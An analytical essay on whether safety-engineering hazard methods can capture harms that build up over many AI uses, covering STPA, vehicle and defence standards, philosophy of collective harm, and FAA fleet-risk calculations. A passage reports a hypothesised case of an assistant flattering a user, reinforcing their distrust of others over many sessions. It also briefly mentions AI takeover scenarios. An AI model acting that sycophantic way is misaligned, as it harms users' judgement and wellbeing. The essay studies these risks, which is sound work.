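# Aggregate harms from AI use and whether hazard analysis can represent them

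## Hazards, losses and the system boundary

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to list the dangerous states a system could get into, so that they can prevent those states before anyone gets hurt. They apply it to aircraft, chemical plants and power stations, and some researchers now want to apply it to AI. There it has trouble with harms that build up over many uses. Suppose an AI assistant answers a million questions for the members of some profession, and every answer is correct and useful, but a year later fewer of those people can do the work unaided. This may not matter to anyone until the assistant goes down for a day, or until it gets a hard case wrong and no one in the office can tell. Even then, it is hard to single out any one of the million answers as the hazard.

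Loss of skill across a profession is an example of an aggregate harm, meaning one that exists, or that anyone can recognise, only across many uses. No single AI answer is a good candidate for the cause, because the profession would lose the skill even without that answer. There are several kinds of aggregate harm, which arise in different ways. Whether hazard analysis can represent any of them depends a good deal on what "hazard" and "system" mean, and safety engineers use both words more strictly than most people do.

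### Losses and hazards in STPA

A widely used set of definitions comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a problem of control. Older techniques such as fault tree analysis mostly look for possible failures and estimate how likely each one is, while STPA also covers accidents in which nothing failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a practical guide to the method, gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived to drag the cars off. The devices had all worked as their makers intended. The assistant did too, so STPA is a fair method to try on the puzzle.

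An STPA analysis begins by identifying losses. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, and their examples range from death and injury to the loss of customer satisfaction. The analyst identifies the stakeholders (users, producers, customers, operators), asks what each group values, and turns each value into a loss. If a profession values being able to work without the assistant, losing that ability fits this definition. The difficulty arises in the next step, when the analyst identifies hazards.

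A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with some worst-case environment. A system is a set of components that act together to achieve a common goal. The environment is everything outside the system, and the system boundary separates the two.

Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant as an example. For people to die, the plant may have to release radioactive material while the wind is blowing towards a nearby city. The deaths are the loss. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, so both belong to the environment. The hazard is the release of radioactive material, which engineers can control.

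The Handbook gives three criteria for a well-formed hazard:

- It is a state or condition of the system as a whole. A hydraulic leak does not qualify, because it is a component-level cause, and analysts who write down particular causes this early tend to overlook others. Nor does the direction of the wind, which is a state of the environment.
- There is some worst-case environment in which it will lead to a loss. It need not do so every time. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas on a day when the weather carries the gas away from everyone, nobody is harmed, but the release is still a hazard.
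- It is a state to be prevented. "Aircraft in flight" could arguably lead to a loss in a bad enough environment, but an aircraft has to fly to be of any use. A hazard is a state that nobody ever wants the system to be in.

"The assistant has given a correct answer" is a state of the system, and one can imagine an environment in which it contributes to a loss. But it is not a hazard, because giving correct answers is what the assistant is for, just as flying is what an aircraft is for. "Many users can no longer do the work" sounds much more like something to prevent. If the system is only the assistant, though, those users are outside it, and the analyst has to treat their loss of skill as part of the environment, like the wind around an aircraft. With the boundary drawn there, neither statement describes a hazard, so the puzzle has no answer.

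The rest of the analysis builds on the list of hazards. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a requirement that aircraft keep the minimum separation. The analyst then models who or what controls the system, looks for control actions that could break a constraint, and asks why those actions might happen. STPA is iterative, and its later steps sometimes reveal new hazards that the analyst can add, but the analyst won't look for the causes of a hazard that is never listed.

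### Where the boundary goes

So a lot depends on the system boundary, and the analyst has to choose it because no fact about the machinery determines where it should be. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst".

Leveson and Thomas advise including in the system the parts over which its designers have some control. Safety engineers want to eliminate hazards or reduce their effects, and they can do neither to something they cannot change. If "wind blows towards city" were listed as a hazard, the plant's engineers could do nothing about it. Leveson and Thomas present this as the most useful way to draw the boundary for engineering purposes, so an analyst with other purposes could draw it elsewhere. They also require only *some* control. Designers of an AI assistant do not control how a user's skills develop, but they do decide whether the assistant explains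 its work or just gives a result, so it is not obvious whether the user's skills fall inside the boundary.

Thomas (2020), in the teaching slides *Introduction to STPA*, describes a hazard as "something we can control in the design". The slides also show that a system's boundary depends on what the analysts can find out about and change. In one exercise, the analysts start from a rough diagram of a chemical company, with a corporate manager and a sales office at the top, the plant's managers and workers below them, and the local community off to one side. Thomas asks the class to suppose that they can get information about the plant and fix problems in it. The boundary then goes around the plant and leaves the corporate manager outside. A more detailed diagram of the same company shows the corporate manager setting the plant's production goals, which could affect how safely it runs. If the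 analysts had some authority over head office, they would have good reason to include it in the system.

The system in a hazard analysis can be quite large, judging by the Handbook's account of air traffic. Here the system is a national or international airspace with many aircraft and companies. Leveson and Thomas write that if every airline could fly at any time and by any route, chaos might follow when everyone tried to land at Chicago, New York or Heathrow at 5 pm. The danger would come from how the flights combine, not from any single flight plan. Air traffic control manages this danger for the airspace as a whole, sometimes by giving an individual plane a worse route. This is easier because a controller can tell a pilot to wait.

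Leveson and Thomas also interpret "control" broadly, to include redundant parts, interlocks, maintenance procedures, government regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture. On that reading, "some control" can extend well beyond what a product's own engineers can change.

### A narrower definition for road vehicles

The car industry defines a hazard differently. It uses *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization that engineers usually call ISO 26262, which covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the system under study, and harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. According to the summary in Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*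 (2024), malfunctioning means a failure or any behaviour that departs from the design intent.

A million good answers that together erode users' skills do not meet ISO 26262's definition of a hazard, because the assistant did not malfunction and the loss of a skill is not an injury. Widening the system boundary to include more users would not help much, because there would still be no malfunction. ISO 26262 therefore looks like strong evidence for the view that hazard methods cannot represent aggregate harm.

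The car safety standard ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunction, but a note limits that definition to the ISO 26262 series and gives the more general meaning of hazard as a potential source of harm. The standard refers to malfunction because it deals with electronics that go wrong. Other definitions don't require one. In the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which apply to British defence contractors, a hazard can be any item, event, activity or situation with the potential to cause injury, ill-health, or damage to property or the environment. The car standard's definition may also change, because ISO had a new version of the vocabulary at the working-draft stage in March 2026.

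Koopman and Widen think the narrow definition is already inadequate for driverless cars. They argue that it implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. A companion standard, ISO 21448, relaxes this assumption by adding hazards that come from incomplete specifications or the limits of the technology, but the emphasis is still on the vehicle's behaviour and on crashes. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and many such cases involve no dangerous driving. For example, a car that cannot handle a situation may stop where it is, to be safe, and block a fire engine.

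Koopman and Widen's example closest to the puzzle concerns public transport, which is far safer per mile than driving. If robotaxis were exactly as safe as human drivers but drew enough passengers away from buses and trains, total deaths could rise even though no robotaxi had done anything wrong on any trip. Koopman and Widen consider analysing every hazard at that scale beyond the scope and resources of a typical vehicle safety team. They would rather turn wider concerns into constraints on how the vehicle may behave. Their judgement is about what a carmaker can manage, and it leaves open whether someone with a wider remit could do the larger analysis.

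### Safety cases, and why general-purpose models strain them

In many industries, hazard analysis supports a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably "safe for a given application in a given environment", in the Ministry of Defence's wording. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Its sample objective for an AI system is to keep the yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. A safety case could show that a system meets this objective even while a profession gradually lost the skills to do its job, because that loss is not an event with a death toll. Developers can add other objectives, but someone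 has to identify them first.

The scope bears most on the boundary. It should describe the system, the setting in which people will use it, and the changes to either that would call for a new safety case. For a railway signalling system, this is a lot of work, but the task is clear enough. For a general-purpose AI model, it is hard even to say what the system is. Under the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model is only a component, which becomes a system when someone adds further parts such as a user interface, and a general-purpose model can go into many different downstream systems. Those further parts matter to safety. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a model's behaviour depends heavily on how people prompt it, which tools it can reach and how it fits into their work, and the model may also change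 in updates that the system's owner does not control.

The number of uses is another difficulty. Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually when developers release a model widely for open-ended use, and they suggest that safety cases may have to be limited to specific applications. There is little guidance available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists how to draw consistent boundaries as an unsolved problem for models that many organisations reuse and build into their own products. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the outside reviewers report that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools and memory.

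One option is to draw the system boundary narrowly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of RobotCorp, a company that uses an AI coding agent. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it and treats the underlying model as part of the environment, along with the internet and the law. This is sensible for RobotCorp, which can change the configuration but not the model. But if a thousand other companies built agents on the same model and drew the same boundary, each would have a tidy safety case, and the combined effect of all the agents would fall outside every company's system.

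### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that hazard analysis can deal with aggregate harms could mean that it cannot represent them no matter where the analyst draws the system boundary, or that it fails to represent them when the boundary encloses only a single interaction or product.

The sweeping claim is that the methods themselves cannot represent aggregate harms. A single hazard that meets all three of the Handbook's criteria and captures an aggregate harm would refute it. The claim about small boundaries would survive that counterexample and could matter a great deal in practice, because the analyst usually works for a company with one product and has no control over other companies' products.

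The two explanations also call for different remedies. If hazard methods cannot represent aggregate harms at all, people who worry about a profession losing its skills need a different method. If the fault lies in the boundary, they can keep the method and draw a population boundary around all the users, or all the products, whose combined effect is at issue. They would then need to find someone with enough control over what is inside that boundary to act on the results.

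## Four ways in which many uses add up to a harm

A population boundary is only useful if the analyst knows what to look for inside it, and aggregate harms build up in different ways. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether, after something has gone wrong, an investigator with perfect records could identify the conversations that caused the harm. This investigator can read every conversation that anyone had with an AI assistant, and knows what each user did next and what came of it.

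No real investigator has, or should have, records like these. With them, an investigator could find a culprit for some aggregate harms, though it would take a lot of work. For other harms, there would be no culprit to find, even if the investigator read every record.

### Additive harm

An additive harm is a total made of separate harmful events, each of which someone could in principle find and count. If there are n uses, and h₁ is the harm from the first use, h₂ the harm from the second and so on, the total is

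H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Most of these terms will be zero. Suppose an assistant answers 10 million questions about medicine doses, and one answer in 100,000 leads someone to take a dose that injures them. That makes 100 injuries. The investigator can find the 100 conversations, and if the assistant had answered correctly in any one of them, there would have been 99 injuries.

Additive harm is the easiest of the four for hazard analysis to represent. An analyst can identify a hazard such as "the assistant recommends a dangerous dose" by thinking about a single conversation. The size of the total harm is easier to miss, because a risk of one in 100,000 per conversation sounds small. Engineers therefore also calculate fleet risk, the expected harm from all units of a product over a stated period.

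### Threshold harm

Other harms occur only when many contributions, each negligible, together pass some level. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, asks whether you have a reason not to take a shortcut across a beautiful lawn that will die if enough people cross it. Suppose the grass recovers from up to 200 crossings a week but dies from more. An AI route planner sends 300 people across in one week, because the shortcut saves each person half a minute, and the lawn dies. The investigator can name all 300, but each can truthfully reply that the other 299 would have killed the grass anyway.

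If c₁, c₂ and so on are the contributions, T is the level they have to pass and L is the loss, then

H = 0 if c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ T

H = L if c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ > T

where every c is tiny compared with T. For the lawn, each c is one crossing and T is 200. Real thresholds are often less sharp than this, and the grass would probably get patchy first.

Philosophers, lawyers and economists studied such cases long before AI. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called them "accumulative harms" in *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about what the criminal law may forbid. Air pollution is the standard example. One car's exhaust does no noticeable harm to anyone, but the exhaust of enough cars makes the air bad to breathe. If the state may forbid only conduct that harms other people, it seems to have no grounds for stopping any particular driver. Feinberg answers that a public body has to decide how much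 pollution to allow in total and then divide that amount up with permits or standards. A driver or factory then does wrong by exceeding its share, and it has a share only because the scheme assigns one.

The economist Alfred Kahn named the problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. Travellers decided one trip at a time to drive, fly or take the bus, and eventually the railway lost so many passengers that it stopped running. It had been the most dependable way to travel in bad weather, and people might well have paid something to keep it available. But nobody asked them whether they would. They chose only how to make their next trip, and each choice may have been sensible.

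The most famous example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

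Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that these "Harmless Torturers" do nothing wrong, and he gave two explanations of why they act wrongly. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer makes a thousand people's pain slightly worse, which adds up to a great deal of pain. If it can't, each torturer acts wrongly by belonging to a group that together causes great suffering. Parfit favoured the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it. Four years later, in the rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew that explanation and wrote that "the mistake was mine".

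Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the same puzzle about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak as about torture machines. Both accidents killed people and made others ill, but they also allegedly had slight, painless and imperceptible effects on large numbers of other people.

### Does one contribution have to make the difference?

If one particular crossing killed the lawn, the investigator could identify it as the cause, and threshold harm would look more like additive harm with one very large term. Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that in every such case some act must make a difference.

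Kagan's main example is buying chicken in a supermarket. The butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold, rather than ordering one after each sale. A customer's purchase will therefore probably change nothing, but it has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and slaughtered. Its expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one more chicken raised and slaughtered, the same as if the butcher ordered them singly. More generally, if n acts cause a total harm B, and someone has no idea which acts will trigger it, each act has an expected harm of roughly B/n. Kagan concludes that a customer who cares about consequences has a reason not to buy the chicken.

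Even when there is a precise trigger, such as every 25th sale, the harm can't be traced to one purchase from the records. Kagan's own working implies that on any given day, either every customer's purchase made a difference or none did. Suppose the shop sells 67 chickens in a day. The butcher orders two crates of 25 and would have done the same after selling 66, so no customer made a difference. That includes the 50th, because if that person had walked past, the next customer would have been the 50th. If the shop sells exactly 50, every customer made a difference, because the butcher would have ordered only one crate after 49 sales.

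The torture machine seems harder for Kagan, because it has no obvious threshold like the butcher's crate. Kagan replies that the case as described is impossible. He imagines asking the victim "Are you in pain?" at each setting from 0 to 1,000. At 0 the answer is no. If no two neighbouring settings feel different, the answer at 1 must also be no, and so on up to 1,000. But at 1,000 the victim is in agony and says yes. The answer must therefore change somewhere, and at that point one more turn of the switch makes a perceptible difference.

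Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) quotes two of her main points and answers them. One concerns a village that overfishes its lake. Kagan assumes that the fish population crashes when the village takes one fish too many. Nefsky thinks there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest.

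Her other point concerns a machine that registers only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time, and at some moment the reading jumps from 0 to 1. Nefsky says the last billionth of a volt probably didn't cause the jump. The voltage was already close enough for the reading to change at any time, and some small disturbance in the machine or the room determined when it did. The same could be true of a torture victim whose pain gets worse just as someone turns a switch.

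*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* defends Kagan on both counts. It argues that only the word "healthy" is vague, and that each fish taken leaves the population slightly less able to recover. It also argues that if the small disturbances in the machine are held fixed, there must be a lowest voltage at which the reading would have changed, so some increase made the difference, even if it was not the latest one. I find this convincing about voltages and fish, but I am less sure about pain, because a victim's experience may not vary in steps as small as the current's.

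Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, partly agrees with each side. The leading theories of vagueness all imply Kagan's claim that every case of this kind has an exact threshold. But people may be unable to perceive when it is crossed, so if only perceptible pain matters, crossing it may do no harm that counts.

Whichever philosophers are right, the contributions are interchangeable, and once the total is well past the threshold, removing any one of them changes nothing that people care about. The investigator can still measure what each contribution adds to, without waiting for the philosophers to agree. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses Kagan's term "underlying dimension" for this and distinguishes it from the outcome that matters morally. For the lawn, the underlying dimension is the number of crossings and the outcome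 is dead grass.

This distinction also helps with a difficulty in Parfit's appeal to groups. Nefsky points out in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that someone whose act makes no difference can ask why it belongs to the group of harmful acts. The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren propose counting everyone who adds to the underlying dimension. Nefsky doubts that this alone gives anyone a moral reason to stop, but it is a workable rule for an analyst who only wants to know whom to put inside a population boundary.

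### Correlation harm

A correlation harm comes from many uses being alike, even if each is good taken alone. Take a committee of five people who decide by majority vote. Each of them gets 10% of cases wrong, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake tells you nothing about whether the others are mistaken too. The committee goes wrong only when at least three members do:

- Exactly three err: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
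- Exactly four err: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- All five err: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which members err. The total is 0.00856, so the committee gets about 0.86% of cases wrong.

Now all five start using the same AI tool and voting as it recommends. The tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and in those cases all five members are wrong. Each member's error rate has halved, but the committee's has risen from 0.86% to 5%, a nearly sixfold increase. Over 10,000 cases, the number of wrong individual votes falls from about 5,000 to 2,500, while the number of wrong decisions rises from about 86 to 500. This happens because the other members used to outvote most mistakes, which they can't do when everyone makes the same one.

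The tool's accuracy is not to blame. If the five members used five different tools, each wrong 5% of the time but independently of the others, the committee would err in only about 0.12% of cases. This gives a way to define the harm:

Correlation harm = harm when the errors coincide − harm if the same error rates were independent

For the committee, that is 5% − 0.12%, or about 4.9 percentage points. To do no worse than the original committee, a shared tool would have to be wrong in less than 0.86% of cases. A single member is wrong almost twelve times as often as that.

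The members probably won't all switch on the same day. If the tool's errors are independent of those made by members who don't use it, the committee's error rate changes like this:

| Members using the tool | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% |
| 1 | 0.61% |
| 2 | 1.45% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 5.00% |

When the first member of the five-member committee switches to the tool, the committee's error rate falls. When a second switches, it rises above its original level. Once a third switches, the tool's answer determines the majority vote, whatever the other two members do. Yet each member who switches halves their own error rate, so anyone who checks the members one at a time will see only improvement.

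The investigator can find the 500 cases in which the tool was wrong, but correcting the answer that one member received would only change a 5–0 vote for the wrong option to 4–1. The harm depends on several members receiving wrong answers on the same case, which the investigator can see only by comparing the members' records. An analyst could reasonably count the tool's recommendation as one event that reaches five people, call the harm additive, and list 500 bad recommendations. Counting this way requires a system boundary that includes the whole committee.

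Correlation harm doesn't require anyone to be wrong, either. Five people could each use the same tool to write a good essay and produce five essays that are too similar. This is the worry about convergence in writing and opinion.

### Feedback harm

A feedback harm arises because earlier uses worsen the conditions that later uses depend on. Parfit also gives an example of this, about fishermen on a large lake. Each catches more if he doesn't limit his fishing, and each has only a trivial effect on what any other fisherman catches. But they all do this, and after a few seasons they can't catch enough to feed their families.

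Suppose the lake starts with 1,000 fish, and each year the fish left after the fishing season increase by a quarter. If the village catches 200 a year, the remaining 800 grow back to 1,000, and this can go on forever. If it catches 250 a year, the stock falls to about 938 after one year and 859 after two. By the start of the eighth year only about 58 fish are left, so the village can no longer catch the 250 it took in each earlier year.

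In general, let sₜ be the condition of whatever the uses depend on at time t, and uₜ the use that people make of it:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, uₜ)

hₜ = h(sₜ, uₜ)

The first line gives the next condition as a function of the present condition and present use. For the lake, this function is sₜ₊₁ = 1.25 × (sₜ − uₜ). The second line gives the harm at time t, which depends on the condition left by earlier uses. A similar thing could happen to an online forum where programmers answer each other's questions. If they take their questions to an AI model that learned from the forum, new posts may dwindle, and later models will have less to learn from.

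With feedback, the order of the conversations can matter, so the investigator would have to read the records in sequence. A conversation from the eighth year might look identical to one from the first and do harm only because of what happened between them. By contrast, shuffling the records would not change an additive total or the number of people who crossed the lawn that week.

A harm can belong to more than one of these kinds. A profession might gradually lose its skills through feedback, as fewer experts remain to train newcomers, and then pass a threshold when too few people are left to check the AI's work.

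### Slow routes to catastrophe

Much of the debate about the worst risks from AI concerns sudden events, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

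Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Fakes and propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Some problems in the scenario make themselves worse. When governments increase surveillance, for example, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

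In the terms used here, the accumulative hypothesis combines feedback with a threshold. But the contributions it describes, such as an attack on a power grid, are harmful in themselves, unlike footsteps on a lawn. The investigator would easily find such an attack but could miss how much less able it leaves society to withstand the next one. So someone could accept Kasirzadeh's hypothesis without believing that harmless uses of AI add up to a harm, or believe that they do and still think collapse very unlikely. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to say how close any real society is to one.

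Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, puts more weight on how different harms interact. If A is disinformation and B is wider access to dangerous weapons, the claim is that

H(A and B together) > H(A alone) + H(B alone)

and by a wide margin. Adding up separate estimates for each harm would then give too low a total, however good the estimates were. Bales argues only that a catastrophe of this sort is plausible enough to deserve study.

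### One person's history and many people's

In Parfit's two torturer cases, the victims suffer the same pain, but an investigator would need different records to explain it. In the Bad Old Days, each torturer inflicts all of one victim's pain, so one torturer's record is enough. In the second case, each of a thousand torturers inflicts a tiny part of every victim's pain, so the investigator needs all thousand records to explain what happened to one victim. AI harms can likewise build up within one user's history or across many users.

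*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives an example of how harm might build up for one user. Someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible and breaks no rule. But over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same story, with reassurance that fits the user better each time, and the user finds it harder to consider other explanations. A company that keeps the conversation history could detect this pattern without looking beyond its own product. It could not learn from one committee member's history that the other four members use the same tool.

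Effects can also accumulate within a single conversation. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a workplace chatbot whose linked components turn the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a formal report of a mental health crisis. This may be a serious failure, but it is not an aggregate harm because it takes only one conversation.

Li and colleagues think people who work on AI safety tend to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this "trajectory neglect". A slow change in a user's confidence may leave no evidence as clear as the text of a dangerous answer, which someone can copy and inspect. The cause of the change is also hard to identify. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have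 contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely.

An analyst also can't simply count small failures. Li and colleagues note that repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, and that details a user shares for separate tasks can reveal much more when someone combines them. They conclude that a developer shouldn't assume a system is safe for sustained use just because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable.

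The cited evidence that such harms occur is limited. In a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues, the assigned types of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more fared worse, but they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may have been a symptom of their troubles. A three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues did find that a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions.

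Li and colleagues do not treat repeated use as harmful in itself. Repetition can help people learn, and studies have found that AI companions make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. Advice is often meant to change what someone believes or does, so a change in the user is weak evidence of harm. Anyone who suspects a harm has to name the bad outcome and then examine whether AI use contributes to it. STPA also starts with losses, and a doubling in how much people talk to the assistant over a year is not in itself a loss.

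## Adding up risk across a fleet or user base

Once an analyst has named a loss and a hazard that leads to it, calculating additive harm takes little more than arithmetic. The analyst has to estimate how often the hazard will occur across all copies of a product and how much harm it will do each time. Safety engineers already do this for weapons and airliners, so hazard methods can represent at least this kind of aggregate harm.

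### One item and the whole fleet

The US military's safety standard, which engineers call MIL-STD-882E, distinguishes between the risk from one item and the risk from all of them. Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), to give the standard its proper title, contractors rate each hazard by the severity of the accident it could cause and by how probable that accident is. Each level of probability has two descriptions:

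| Level | In the life of one item | Across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often | Occurs continuously |
| Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently |
| Occasional | Likely to occur at some time | Will occur several times |
| Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected |
| Improbable | So unlikely that it may never occur | Unlikely, but possible |

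A sixth level is for hazards that engineers have eliminated.

The two columns can't match for fleets of every size. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident over the life of one vehicle, which is within the standard's example range for "Remote". An army with 50 of these vehicles should expect 0.005 accidents and will probably never have one. An army with 20,000 should expect two, and has an 86% chance of at least one. A footnote to the numerical examples therefore says that analysts should define the fleet size. Both the footnote and the numbers are in an appendix of optional guidance. Gill (2012) notes in *MIL-STD-882E* that the 2012 revision removed the numbers from the main text. The current issue, Change 1 of September 2023, added material on harm to civilians. Hales (2023) lists its revisions in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group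 Status*, and none are to the probability tables.

The fleet column covers how often accidents happen, but the severity rating still applies to one accident at a time. An accident that costs less than $100,000 and causes no serious injury counts as "Negligible", and a Negligible hazard can never rate higher than "Medium", even if it is Frequent. A thousand accidents costing $90,000 each would cost $90 million, nine times the amount that makes a single accident "Catastrophic", but the hazard would still be rated Medium. Rating severity this way could be a poor fit for software with hundreds of millions of users, where small harms can add up to a lot of harm.

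### How the FAA calculates fleet risk

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, does calculate a total. It uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) when someone finds a problem in airliners that are already in service, and the FAA has to decide whether to order a fix. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* works through an invented example, in which a control unit for the passengers' entertainment system short-circuits on an aircraft called the ACME 10P. The engineer needs four inputs:

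1. **Frequency.** The fleet has had nine short circuits in 8.64 million flight hours, or about 1.04 per million hours.
2. **Exposure.** An average of 335 aircraft will fly 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years. That is about 8.5 million hours, in which the engineer should expect 8.8 more short circuits.
3. **Conditional probability.** One of the nine short circuits burned through its container. The engineer judges that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire, and that nine such fires in ten would bring the aircraft down. Multiplying 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 gives 0.005, or one crash for every 200 short circuits.
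4. **Severity.** Past crashes of this type killed 0.68 people for each person on board.

The fleet risk is then

8.8 × 0.005 × 0.68 ≈ 0.03

The FAA calls the unit a "weighted event". One weighted event is equivalent to a crash that kills everyone on board. For aircraft that carry 150 people or more, the engineer multiplies the number of weighted events by the number of people on board to get the expected number of deaths. The guideline is 0.02 weighted events for smaller aircraft and three deaths for larger ones, which are equivalent for an aircraft carrying exactly 150 people.

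Individual risk is the chance that a person on board will die in an hour of flying, so it leaves out the exposure. For the ACME 10P, it is 1.04 in a million × 0.005 × 0.68, or about 3.5 in a billion, and the guideline is 100 in a billion. The risk to each passenger is nearly 30 times lower than the guideline, but the fleet risk is 50% above its own guideline, and the handbook concludes that the problem appears to warrant a mandatory fix. If ACME's fleet were half the size, the fleet risk would be 0.015 and would meet the guideline, even though every aircraft would have the same faulty part.

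The FAA also checks individual risk because a very small fleet could have a low total risk and still be dangerous to fly in. It doesn't treat either guideline as a rule that requires action, and its managers can consider other factors.

TARAM also defines which aircraft to count. The FAA normally includes every affected aircraft in the world, even those not yet built, across all models that have the same fault. It can act on the result because it has the power to order changes to aircraft that other people own.

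### The 737 MAX calculation

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the aircraft's nose down, apparently because of faulty sensor data. The FAA sent airlines instructions for pilots in November, and on 3 December it completed a TARAM analysis of the risk if Boeing left the software unchanged. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and, according to the House Transportation Committee's account in FlightGlobal, that 1% of crews would fail to follow the instructions. It estimated that there would be 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths, almost a thousand times the draft handbook's guideline of three.

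News reports disagree about how long the FAA assumed the fleet would fly. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45 years, The Columbian gives 30 to 40, and Gizmodo gives 30 to 45. The total of 15.4 predicted fatal crashes covers the fleet's whole life, so the disagreement affects only the rate, which is about one crash every two years over 30 years or one every three over 45.

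The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That decision is easier to defend than a forecast of 15 crashes suggests, because the forecast covers decades of flying by a fleet that Boeing had mostly not built yet. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years each, 15.4 accidents is one per 9,400 aircraft-years. Only about 400 MAXs were in service in early 2019, and in four months they would have flown about 133 aircraft-years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of a crash in that time was roughly 1 in 70.

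An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, a little over four months after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people. The 1 in 70 estimate was probably too low, although events that unlikely do sometimes happen. The assumption about crews is an obvious possible cause, because the predicted number of accidents is proportional to the share of crews assumed not to follow the instructions. If that share had been set at 10%, the same calculation would have given 154 accidents.

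### What the National Academies criticised

Congress ordered an independent review after the crashes. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the reviewers, so the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) is about the method in general. The committee thought the definitions of fleet risk and individual risk were reasonable, and that it was reasonable to multiply probabilities along a chain of causes. It mostly criticized the numbers that engineers put in and what the FAA did with the results.

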